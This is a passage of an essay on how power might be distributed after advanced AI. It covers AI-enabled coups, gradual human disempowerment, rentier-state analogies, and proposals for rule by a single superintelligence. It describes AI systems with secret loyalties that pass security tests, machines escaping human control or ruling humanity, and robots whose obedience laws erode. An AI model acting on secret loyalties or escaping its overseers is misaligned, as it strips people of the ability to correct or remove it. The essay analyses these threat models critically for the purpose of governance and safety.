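Overthrowing a government usually takes many people, and any of them can reveal the plot. Suppose a general needs 2,000 officers and soldiers, each with an independent 0.5% chance of warning the authorities. The chance that nobody does is 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 20 accomplices it is about 90%. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, and soldiers often wait to see what others do, so the chances aren't independent. But the need for accomplices is still a strong protection against coups, and machines could remove that need.

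*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A president or general could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. AI developers could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later act on the developers' behalf. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until no one can stop them.

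An intelligence explosion would make all of this easier. A company six months ahead of its rivals normally has a somewhat better product. If AI is improving AI very quickly, six months could be the difference between ordinary software and the best military strategist in the world, and at first only people inside the company could use it. A secret loyalty could also spread if each generation of AI systems trains the next, so a plotter might need to corrupt only one generation.

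The machines in these scenarios are already obedient, so making them more obedient wouldn't help. Burnham's first guardrail, that AI should do what people want, doesn't specify which people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, check systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert a whole army. These measures all take some control away from whoever is at the top of the chain of command.

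A coup would also be dangerous for its leader. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that the leader has to trust the machines to carry out the coup and can't easily use humans to control them at the same time. If the machines had aims of their own, they would then have a good opportunity to pursue them. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but one who otherwise expects to lose office or go to prison might still go ahead.

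This argument is untested, since nobody has yet staged such a coup. It also assumes that the plotters have a large lead in AI. If the courts, the opposition and foreign governments have AI of similar quality, they can use it to look for the plot and resist it.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, meaning the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to rely on machines. They describe how it could happen in the economy, culture and the state.

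In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. People are therefore both the main customers and the main workforce. A café sells coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If machines do the work, people lose those wages, and unless somebody redistributes the money, they can no longer afford the coffee.

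This can happen even if no company wants it, because a company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people won't spend years training for a job they expect a machine to take, and employers won't pay to train them, so the job goes to a machine even sooner. The warning signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

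According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk on what happens when machines can do all the work, an economy can carry on even if most people can't buy anything. Machines and their owners can be customers, and they might buy power stations and data centres instead of consumer goods such as coffee. No economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past because human labour was the bottleneck in production.

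Culture is harder to measure, but a similar argument applies. Until now, ideas could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. If machines write, select and repeat most of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Later, a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, and one odd character doesn't show that culture is escaping human control. The more immediate concern is that someone who gets news, advice and company from an AI also forms political opinions with its help.

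Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The laws could become so complex that citizens need an AI to read them. Automated surveillance could let the government predict and prevent protests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what society does. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because machines can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

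### Why one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to control the economy, or culture to control the state, can backfire. In a country where AI does most of the work, for example, the government might tax AI companies to pay every adult an income. The payments would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their money. If it later cut the payments, they couldn't threaten to stop work or withhold taxes.

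The companies can still threaten to move abroad or spend some of their profits on lobbying. When voters ask their AI assistants whether the tax is a good idea, they are using products made by the companies that pay it. Parliament could give the government power over what the assistants may say, but then the government would control much of what voters hear about the government. In this example, people keep their incomes and their votes but become less and less able to protect either.

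A country could end up under an overpowering state or under companies that the state can't control. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier call these outcomes the "despotic Leviathan" and the "absent Leviathan". They build on an earlier theory that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between the two, where state and society are both strong. Any remedy that strengthens either the state or society can push the country out of this corridor.

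People can rely on machines without losing power permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people also lose any realistic way to restore their influence. People who hand over a task may still have the right to take it back, a replacement for the machine, and institutions able to change the arrangement. In the example, this would mean that parliament could still switch the tax office to another system, and that the old system couldn't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect this ability to weaken, but they don't establish that it must disappear.

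### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, get much of their money from something other than their people's work, usually oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI will put governments and companies in the same position. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. When the money comes from oil, schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves. AI would be worse, because a country needs at least some people to extract and sell oil, and oil eventually runs out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop its people's skills before that happens, but a government funded by AI would have no such reason.

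Norway is a counterexample. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, yet the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine credit its institutions, since Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press decades before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

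This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway is a weaker test than it seems. If oil provides 30% of the government's revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere, so Norway has always needed its people's work. Its experience shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not what a democracy would do if its citizens produced nothing that anyone needed.

Revenue shares alone are a poor guide to how a government will treat its people, which weakens Drago and Laine's claim that we will know the curse is taking hold when governments' revenues look more like those of resource-rich states. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

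Dictatorships also differ widely in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's sultan and most other Gulf monarchs to build welfare states.

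People can therefore do well without being economically useful if their votes count or they can frighten their rulers, which is an objection to the simplest version of the intelligence curse. But the protection in Oman depended on the ruler's fear of an uprising, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that fear. They add that a ruler who grants welfare under threat can withdraw it once the threat has passed. Norway's protection looks sturdier, though it depends on officials and police obeying an election result when the government would rather ignore it.

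### Does competition leave governments a choice?

Competition with other societies might prevent a government from looking after its people, even if it wants to. Two speakers disagreed about this at a workshop on society after advanced AI, held on July 14, 2025. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology has eroded welfare in the past. As Schaeffer (2025) records in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the argument was that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes, so competition selects some institutions and eliminates others over time. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that treat people badly, those institutions spread, even if the technology looks harmless.

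The paper behind the talk, *Anarchy as Architect*, appeared in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Kulveit and colleagues quote its claim that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The steps of the argument are close to truisms, and the conclusion depends on how strong the competition is and how much of a disadvantage it is to treat people well.

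A simple calculation shows why the kind of welfare matters. Take two states that each produce 100 units in the first year. Machines do all the work, and whatever a state invests doubles within a year. One state invests everything. The other first spends 10 units a year on its citizens, so its output Y follows

Y(next year) = 2 × (Y(this year) − 10)

If a state spends a fixed 10 units a year on its citizens, its economy falls behind at first, then settles at about 80% of the size of its rival's. If it spends 10% of its output on them every year, its economy drops to 35% of its rival's size after ten years and 12% after twenty. Competition is therefore much harder on a state that gives its people a constant share of output than on one that gives them a constant standard of living. But after ten years, the fixed 10 units are only about 0.01% of the state's output. Its people live as well as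 before but control almost none of that output, which is relative disempowerment.

A side with a 20% disadvantage could still lose a war. The calculation also assumes that the cost of keeping people alive and comfortable stays at 10 units. If machines bid up the price of land and energy as the economy grows, that cost rises, and supporting people at even a modest standard of living could become a serious handicap.

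Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research group, replied directly to MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when successful ones are copied and unsuccessful ones die out. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, there can be an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare. In an equilibrium, neither state gains by changing its strategy on its own.

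A textbook repeated game, which is not Patell's model, shows how this is possible. Each year, two governments choose whether to keep welfare or cut it to build up their armies. If both keep it, each ruler gets 3 points. If both cut it, each gets 1. If only one cuts, that ruler gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, cutting always pays. Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each government keeps welfare until the other cuts it, then cuts its own for good. Let δ be how much a ruler values next year's points compared with this year's. Keeping welfare pays if

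3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 1/2

So rulers who value next year at least half as much as this year have no reason to cheat.

Adding more states makes this harder. Suppose each state has a 2% chance each year of breaking the arrangement for domestic reasons, such as a change of leader. Two states then have about a 67% chance of getting through ten years without a breach, but twenty states have about a 2% chance. The arrangement is fragile even with two states. If both governments are already cutting, neither gains by stopping first, so mutual cutting is also an equilibrium. And if a one-year lead is enough to conquer the other state, as it might be during an intelligence explosion, a state that cheats could win before the other can punish it.

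Removing foreign competition might not help as much as either speaker's argument suggests. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, a study of how states centralise, argues that leaders try to maximise their resources however much foreign competition they face, because they also have rivals at home. A ruler with no foreign enemies could still take as much as possible from the public to stay ahead of those rivals.

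David Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop and is one of Kulveit's co-authors, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after machines can do everything people can. Patell's result shows that competition between states need not always end badly for their citizens, but it doesn't provide such a path.

### Would people let it happen?

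Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the slow route is implausible because it seems to assume that billions of people would watch their influence disappear and do nothing. His main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, when real societies also push back. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people AI threatens include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over its use.

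Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, which might soften the shock of lost jobs. China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI and what people hear about it. The United States leaves much more to companies. He expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI restricts their freedom and resist it. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

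His "social singularity" is a break in society caused by people expecting an intelligence explosion, possibly before one happens. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, their reaction could change how companies develop AI or even stop them from developing it, which might prevent the predicted takeover.

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose power smoothly and uniformly, but this is only partly reassuring. By his own account, the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only short-lived effects. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that societies may not escape this technological trap just because they escaped earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues briefly considered revolt and argued that an automated security force could make it ineffective,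 a claim Jedlička doesn't refute.

Timing matters most here. The Hollywood writers could bargain because studios still needed scripts from them. A general strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on their rulers. Protest is therefore most useful while machines still can't do most jobs, but that is also when the reasons to protest are hardest to see. Jedlička thinks his mechanisms may take years or decades to work, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that much time. The most hopeful part of his argument is that people can react to what they expect. Just as Norway had its institutions before it had oil, people could use their votes and labour early to win protections that are hard to reverse, and those protections may outlast their bargaining power.

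### A small group in command, or nobody

After a coup, power belongs to the few people whose orders the machines obey. If most people lose power gradually instead, it is at first spread more widely, among company owners, senior officials and anyone else with a say over many machines. These people may lose it too, if each of them has to follow the machines' advice or lose to a rival who does. Humans would then still hold the top positions but make few of the decisions.

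Most people might still choose where to live, whom to marry and how to spend their days, perhaps with more money and free time than now. They could be very free from interference but not from domination, because those who control the machines could take all this away. If a coup goes to plan, the machines have no independence. If most people lose power gradually instead, the machines make more and more of society's decisions, though the law may still let their owners switch them off.

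Most people depend on whoever controls the machines for income, safety and perhaps food, while the people in control hardly depend on them. A union would help them less than it helps the workers in the paper-mill town, because the owners of the machines can replace everyone at once, so it would need some source of power other than its members' labour. The rulers depend on the machines more than any king depended on his army, and they have dismissed the people who could have taken over if the machines failed or stopped obeying.

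## Rule by one superintelligence

A ruler who relies on machines for everything could lose control of them, or people might deliberately hand control to a machine, hoping it would govern better than a general or a company founder. In either case, a superintelligence would hold the top rank, with everyone else, including the former rulers, below it.

Most writers who describe such a machine imagine that it would stop anyone from building a rival, enforce a few general rules and provide plenty of goods, but wouldn't manage every detail of people's lives. They differ over how much it would let people decide.

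### What the machine would do

Tegmark describes the idea most fully in his benevolent dictator scenario. The AI first studies people's behaviour, brains and genes to work out what makes human lives go well. It then divides the Earth into sectors, each with its own way of life. A devout person might live in a sector that strictly enforces religious rules. Someone else could spend a week learning physics in the knowledge sector and the weekend in the hedonistic one. Disease, poverty, crime and hangovers no longer exist.

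Each sector makes its own laws, but four bans apply everywhere. Nobody may harm other people, make weapons, evade surveillance or try to create a rival superintelligence. The ban on rivals protects the other three, because a rival could overturn them all. It is also the hardest to enforce. A single successful attempt could end the AI's rule, so the AI has to watch every place where somebody could build a rival. This means it can't let sectors make their own rules about privacy, as they do about religion and marriage.

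Tegmark expects many complaints. Some people want more children than the AI allows, and others resent the surveillance or find their lives hollow. Humanity as a whole also can't choose its own direction. Sectors can change their own laws but can't repeal the four bans, even together.

His other ruling machines strike the balance differently. The last two columns of the table partly spell out what his short descriptions imply.

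| Ruler | What it enforces | What people still decide | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | A ban on any other superintelligence | Nearly everything else, presumably including whether to fight wars | Technology beyond a certain point |
| Protector god | Nothing openly, though it steers events | Everything, as far as they can tell | Knowing who is in charge |
| Benevolent dictator | Four bans, everywhere | Where to live, and the laws of their sector | Privacy, and any say over the whole |
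| Zookeeper | Whatever keeps its humans alive | Very little | Almost everything |

A ruler that leaves more to people protects them less from one another. A gatekeeper that interfered only to stop rivals would let a famine continue. Its ban on rivals would also mean a great loss, since Conn describes technological progress under it as blocked for ever. A protector god could do more good, but it couldn't cure every cancer overnight without revealing that it exists. At the other extreme, Jerry Kaplan, who writes about AI and work, imagines machines keeping humans on a reserve, as humans do with endangered chimpanzees. Animals on a good reserve have food, safety and room to roam, but they don't choose its boundaries.

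### A nanny for 200 years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a ruler with a term of office, which none of the rulers above has.

Goertzel's case begins with the trend that, as technology improves, smaller groups can do more damage with less money and skill. To illustrate the danger, suppose each group able to destroy civilisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so in any given year. Civilisation would then have a 99% chance of surviving the year if there were ten such groups, but a 37% chance if there were a thousand.

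Goertzel thinks that governments are too slow to police this danger and that nobody can halt technological progress, because a country that stopped would give the others an advantage. His ideal solution would be a vastly superhuman AI that stayed friendly while it rewrote itself, but nobody knew how to build one when he was writing. He suggests building a more modest machine to keep order while people work on the ideal one.

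The nanny would be somewhat cleverer than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals. It would have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested it was misreading its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to give up control of the world.

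But the nanny would give up control to a more intelligent AI, not to people, though they would benefit from having had time to work out what that AI should be like. Goertzel suggests relaunching the nanny for another couple of centuries if they still haven't worked this out after 200 years. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that permanently prevents an intelligence explosion.

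The protection for majorities is weaker than it sounds. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the nanny could carry out a plan that 5 billion out of 8.2 billion people opposed, because they would be only 61% of the population. The nanny itself would also estimate what people would oppose. The rule would let people block the nanny's plans but not make it do anything.

Goertzel calls the idea odious, as government is, but asks for a less odious alternative that is still realistic. He says that installing the nanny would require either one party to impose it on everyone or powerful governments to cooperate more than the world had seen. He answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over.

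The proposal makes sense only if a safe nanny is much easier to build than the ideal AI, as Goertzel thinks it is. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Their objection looks stronger now. Goertzel expected designers to write an AI's goals into it explicitly, and conceded that his plan might be harder with a system whose workings they understood poorly. Today's leading systems are much closer to that harder case, because companies train them and then try to find out what the systems have learned.

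Goertzel compares the nanny's lead in intelligence over humans to the lead of humans over apes, which he considers modest. But apes have never been able to hold humans to an agreement, and the nanny's agreement with humans would have to last for 200 years.

### What people decide in the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined daily life under kind machines. His Culture novels describe a civilisation of thirty trillion people, scattered across the galaxy on ships and artificial worlds run by hugely intelligent AIs called Minds. Banks points out in *A few notes on The Culture* that the Culture exists only in his mind and his readers'. It therefore can't be evidence of how machines would behave, but he describes it in enough detail to show who would decide what.

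People in the Culture have a lot of freedom in their own lives. They have no money and hardly any laws. They can switch off pain, change sex over about a year and live for as long as they choose. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery. Banks thinks people hate feeling useless as well as feeling exploited, so the Culture offers enough light supervisory work for anyone who wants it.

They also have a say in some large matters. In one case the entire population voted on whether to go to war. Some who objected to the result broke away and formed their own society.

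Even in Iain M. Banks's fictional utopia, a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a small robot that follows them around to make sure they never kill again. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* discusses a passage in which a character explains that people with a slap-drone also stop being invited to parties, and that this "social death" is the real penalty.

People also have almost no part in designing their rulers, because AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history. They give new AIs a wish to live, to understand and to enjoy their own thoughts. The Minds could read anyone's thoughts, but they consider this taboo and shun any Mind that does it. Citizens' mental privacy therefore depends on a taboo they couldn't enforce themselves. The Culture's enemies call its humans pets, and some characters wonder whether the Minds steer the votes.

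Banks argues that such powerful machines would not take everything, because an AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself and leave nothing to discover. That is true of the Minds because Banks made them curious, but a real machine would enjoy whatever its training had led it to enjoy.

### Sparrow's argument against kind masters

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that he would welcome being the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should want no such thing, however kind the owner. He builds the case on Pettit's account of domination, and it goes roughly like this:

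1. We should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another party can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it never does.
3. A superintelligence would have that ability over everyone.
4. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do but leaves it with the same ability.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree, and we should not want one to exist.

Power is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves see those interests. A tax interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if they can contest it and throw out the government that imposed it. Sparrow says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that a government has to give citizens reasons they can accept and lose its power if they aren't convinced. A superintelligence could give excellent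 reasons and patiently discuss them with each of us, but we couldn't remove it if we remained unconvinced.

He adds Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people under a superintelligence to fail this test, and to find it harder to make plans while they worry about how the superintelligence might respond.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all. He suspects that people who write about friendly AI overlook the problem partly because some of their work is funded by technology companies and their founders, and those companies already have a lot of power over their users. His suspicion may be correct, but it doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

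In a reply, *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) explains why it matters whether life under a friendly superintelligence would be good. People board planes because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is good and the worst is unlikely. Nobody would board if the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived. If life under a friendly superintelligence is like that hijacking, and no better outcome is possible, we can decide against building one without working out how likely the worst outcome is.

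### Promises, exits and votes

One reply to Sparrow is that the ruler would not have arbitrary power, for instance because it might limit its own power. The limit would have to make it unable to act against our interests. A promise would not be enough, because the ruler could break it. Sparrow thinks a guarantee that it will never want to harm us would not be enough either, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with hardwired desires would be a genuine agent. Luck is not persuaded by the doubt about agency, since most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

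Hardwired limits would also prevent anyone from correcting the machine's idea of our interests if it turned out to be slightly wrong or if we changed our minds. Something outside the ruler, such as a second machine with a veto, might hold it back instead. But a machine strong enough to stop the ruler would share its power, so this would no longer be rule by one superintelligence. People would also have to hope that the two machines never agreed to act against human interests.

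People might also be free if they could leave. In the benevolent dictator scenario, they can move between sectors whenever they like, which protects them well against bad local laws but not against the ruler's four bans, which apply in every sector. To get away from those, they would have to leave the Earth. Banks argues that rebels have an advantage in space, because ships and habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient and an attacker may destroy what it wants to control.

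But a ruler that bans rivals can't allow that kind of exit, because emigrants out of its sight could build a superintelligence of their own. The ruler would have to forbid them to leave or send something to watch them. The Culture can let dissenters go because it already shares the galaxy with other powers, and even its dissenters usually take some Minds with them.

Sparrow considers an AI executive that leaves the lawmaking to us. It would ask what we want, listen to our debates and find the best way to do it. He accepts that this would be better than a machine that decides for us, but he objects that our instructions would bind it only as long as it was willing to take them. Consent given once at the start is weaker still. If the nanny's mandate began with a referendum, around eight generations would be born under it without having voted.

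A ruler could hold a referendum every year on whether to step down, and step down if it lost. By a strict reading of Sparrow's test, this ruler dominates people just as much as one that never holds a vote, since it could ignore the result. The test therefore isn't much help in choosing between designs. Pettit allows that freedom from domination comes in degrees, so a republican could prefer the ruler with the referendum, especially if it would struggle to ignore the result. The vote would also have to be honest, and a superintelligence might be able to persuade voters to accept almost anything.

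For now, people seem unlikely to consent to such rule. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Most did not support developing even human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. People could hardly control a machine that ruled over everyone, even if it were safe.

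### Is being left alone enough?

Other critics can accept that a superintelligence would dominate us and ask what harm that does. If it never interferes, we can do everything we could have done without it. Some of Sparrow's answers depend on people fearing the ruler, and they probably wouldn't after it had behaved perfectly for a few centuries. He would still object that people have an inferior status if they live as they do only because a ruler allows it. Some people care a great deal about this, while others would readily accept it in exchange for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

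Luck replaces the superintelligence in Sparrow's argument with God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could vote God out or pass the eyeball test. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well as to the machine. So anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist, and anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to give up one of the premises.

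Luck gives up the premise that we should want to be completely free. In his main example, humanity becomes rich and decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that can never act against our interests has to let this happen, but one that can do so prevents the slaughter. The second AI dominates us, yet the future with it is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as we can have while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

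Some atheists will agree that God would be a tyrant. Even so, the example shows that domination can be worth accepting, so "we should not want it" doesn't follow from "we would be unfree". It doesn't show that domination by any real machine would be worth accepting. Luck's God is good by definition, whereas a machine would be good only if its makers had succeeded in making it so, and Luck isn't especially confident that they would. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet.

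A ruling machine also looks worse than it should when compared with perfect freedom, because many people already live at someone else's mercy. A ban on harming others, enforced everywhere, would free a wife from a violent husband and a dissident from the secret police. Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he recommends. A kind machine might be much better than the small group in command after an AI-enabled coup. But it would replace many masters of limited power with a single master of unlimited power, and people would have nowhere to appeal if it turned out badly.

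### Parents and children

If inequality is unavoidable, it may be better to ask what a good unequal relationship looks like. In a keynote at the July 2025 workshop where MacInnes and Patell disagreed about competing states, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence. He argued that we should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parent and child.

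Parents dominate their children. They decide where a child lives and what it eats, and a five-year-old can't overrule them. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that this is acceptable because removing the power would also destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Parents should choose the least dominating arrangement that still lets them bring a child up well. Under the same rule, a superintelligence would have to hold back wherever doing so did no serious harm.

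Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

Hinton's idea of giving machines maternal feelings makes some sense under Emerson's account of power. A baby's cry gives it power over its mother because she badly wants it to be content and can't get that from anyone else. Hinton is in effect suggesting that we build machines to depend on us in the same way. But the baby controls only a few things. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't choose its school or refuse a vaccination. A machine with maternal feelings might likewise look after us devotedly and constantly overrule us.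 It might also find it easier to stop our complaints with a drug than to meet our needs.

The comparison with children also fails because children grow up, and a good parent prepares them to live without one. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. To grow up in this sense, people would have to catch up with the machine, perhaps by enhancing their own minds. But a human mind enhanced that far would be a rival superintelligence. The gatekeeper and the benevolent dictator would both have to prevent this, so people under either one could never grow up.

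Parents also answer to other people. Relatives interfere, teachers notice bruises, and a court can take a child away and give it to another family. Parents grow old and may come to need the children they once controlled. None of this would apply to a superintelligence that had no superior and never aged. Evolution also shaped most parents over a very long time to love their children, while developers would have to produce the same love in a machine on purpose and get it right early.

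Humanity's position may be closer to that of an ageing parent with capable adult children. The parent made the children, used to be in charge of them and now understands less of the world than they do. Such relationships can go well, in large part because of affection. But the parent also keeps a house, a pension and a vote, and the courts will defend all three against the children. Under a single superintelligence, people would have no such legal protection and would depend entirely on its affection for them.

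### Studying a ruler nobody can control

Most safety research tries to keep machines under control or make them share human values. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024) wants some people to prepare in case this fails. "Post-singularity symbiosis" is his name for the study of how humanity could adapt and survive under a dominant superintelligence while keeping as many of its present values as possible. Nobody would need the results if superintelligence were more than a century away, or if people stopped it or learned to control it, and he allows that any of these could happen.

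The programme assumes that a superintelligence beyond human control will probably arrive, and that whichever one survives will want to preserve its own software and the hardware that runs it. It also assumes that people should try to keep their values within those constraints, though this will be hard.

Yamakawa wants to simulate societies of many AIs to see what values they develop, and whether concern for all intelligent life could arise among them naturally. He also asks what use humans might be to a superintelligence, and proposes estimating the point at which they would stop being useful. Human culture might help machines build their own ethics, much as records of human games helped train early versions of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

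Other proposals for influencing the superintelligence include building an AI modelled on the human brain that could interpret between it and people, and carefully managing the early period before the superintelligence becomes stable. Yamakawa also considers threatening it with a switch that sets off electromagnetic pulses around the world, or bluffing about kill switches that don't exist. He warns that this could destroy trust. Bluffing would probably also fail, since a machine that people can't control is likely to spot a bluff better than they can.

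A third strand deals with how people can find purpose without work, pass on their cultures, design institutions that can recover from shocks, and perhaps spread into space. This is the most practical strand, because much of it would be useful in almost any of the futures Tegmark lists. The attempts to influence the machine are harder to separate from ordinary alignment research, since they work only if people can still shape its values.

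Yamakawa drafts ten principles for human survival. One is to build a decentralised society so that no single AI dominates, yet four others give advice for life under AI control. Perhaps the plan is to prevent AI control while preparing for it, which is reasonable. But his first principle is that people should keep studying the AI's motives and adapting to them. Sparrow describes almost the same behaviour, anticipating what a powerful party wants and taking care not to displease it, as a mark of domination familiar to many women and employees. The advice may still be wise, because people who can't remove a ruler have always had to understand it.

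### One ruler and its subjects

The superintelligence holds all the power in this kind of society. Its builders have great influence while they choose or train its goals, and perhaps none afterward. It rules other machines as well as humans. Under the gatekeeper, helper robots stay slightly below human intelligence, and its first priority would be to stop any cleverer machine.

People might decide almost everything about their own lives, and in the Culture they have more choices than anyone alive today, but they can't change the ruler or the rules it has reserved for itself. People under the gatekeeper or the protector god would be very free by the test of interference, and those in the zoo would not. All of them are unfree by the test of domination, though less so if the ruler found it difficult to ignore a vote. The superintelligence decides its own affairs, within whatever limits its makers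 managed to build in.

People would depend on the ruler for safety and, under the more generous designs, for food, medicine and energy. After a few generations, they might have forgotten how to provide these for themselves. The ruler would have no practical need for people. The Minds keep human crews on their ships because they enjoy the company, and a maternal machine would want its charges to be content. Such a desire gives people some influence over the ruler, as long as only they can satisfy it and the ruler can't or doesn't want to get rid of it.

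## Machines as separate species that reproduce and compete

A gatekeeper has to stop every rival for as long as it rules. If no human or machine ever gains that much control, many AI systems could end up running their own affairs alongside humans. People who write about this future often borrow from biology, treating machines as populations that multiply and compete for room, and ask whether humans could survive the competition.

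### From mind children to digital species

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how they might leave Earth and become independent. Robots first take over all the work on Earth, where laws built into their software keep them obedient. Their companies then move the largest and most dangerous research into space, which has plenty of sunlight and no taxes. When a parent company on Earth fails, its space division has to survive on its own. It rewrites its own software without human voters to direct it, and the built-in laws gradually stop constraining it. People who want to turn themselves into machines also have to leave Earth, and no such laws bind them. Moravec calls both the abandoned divisions and the transformed people "Exes".

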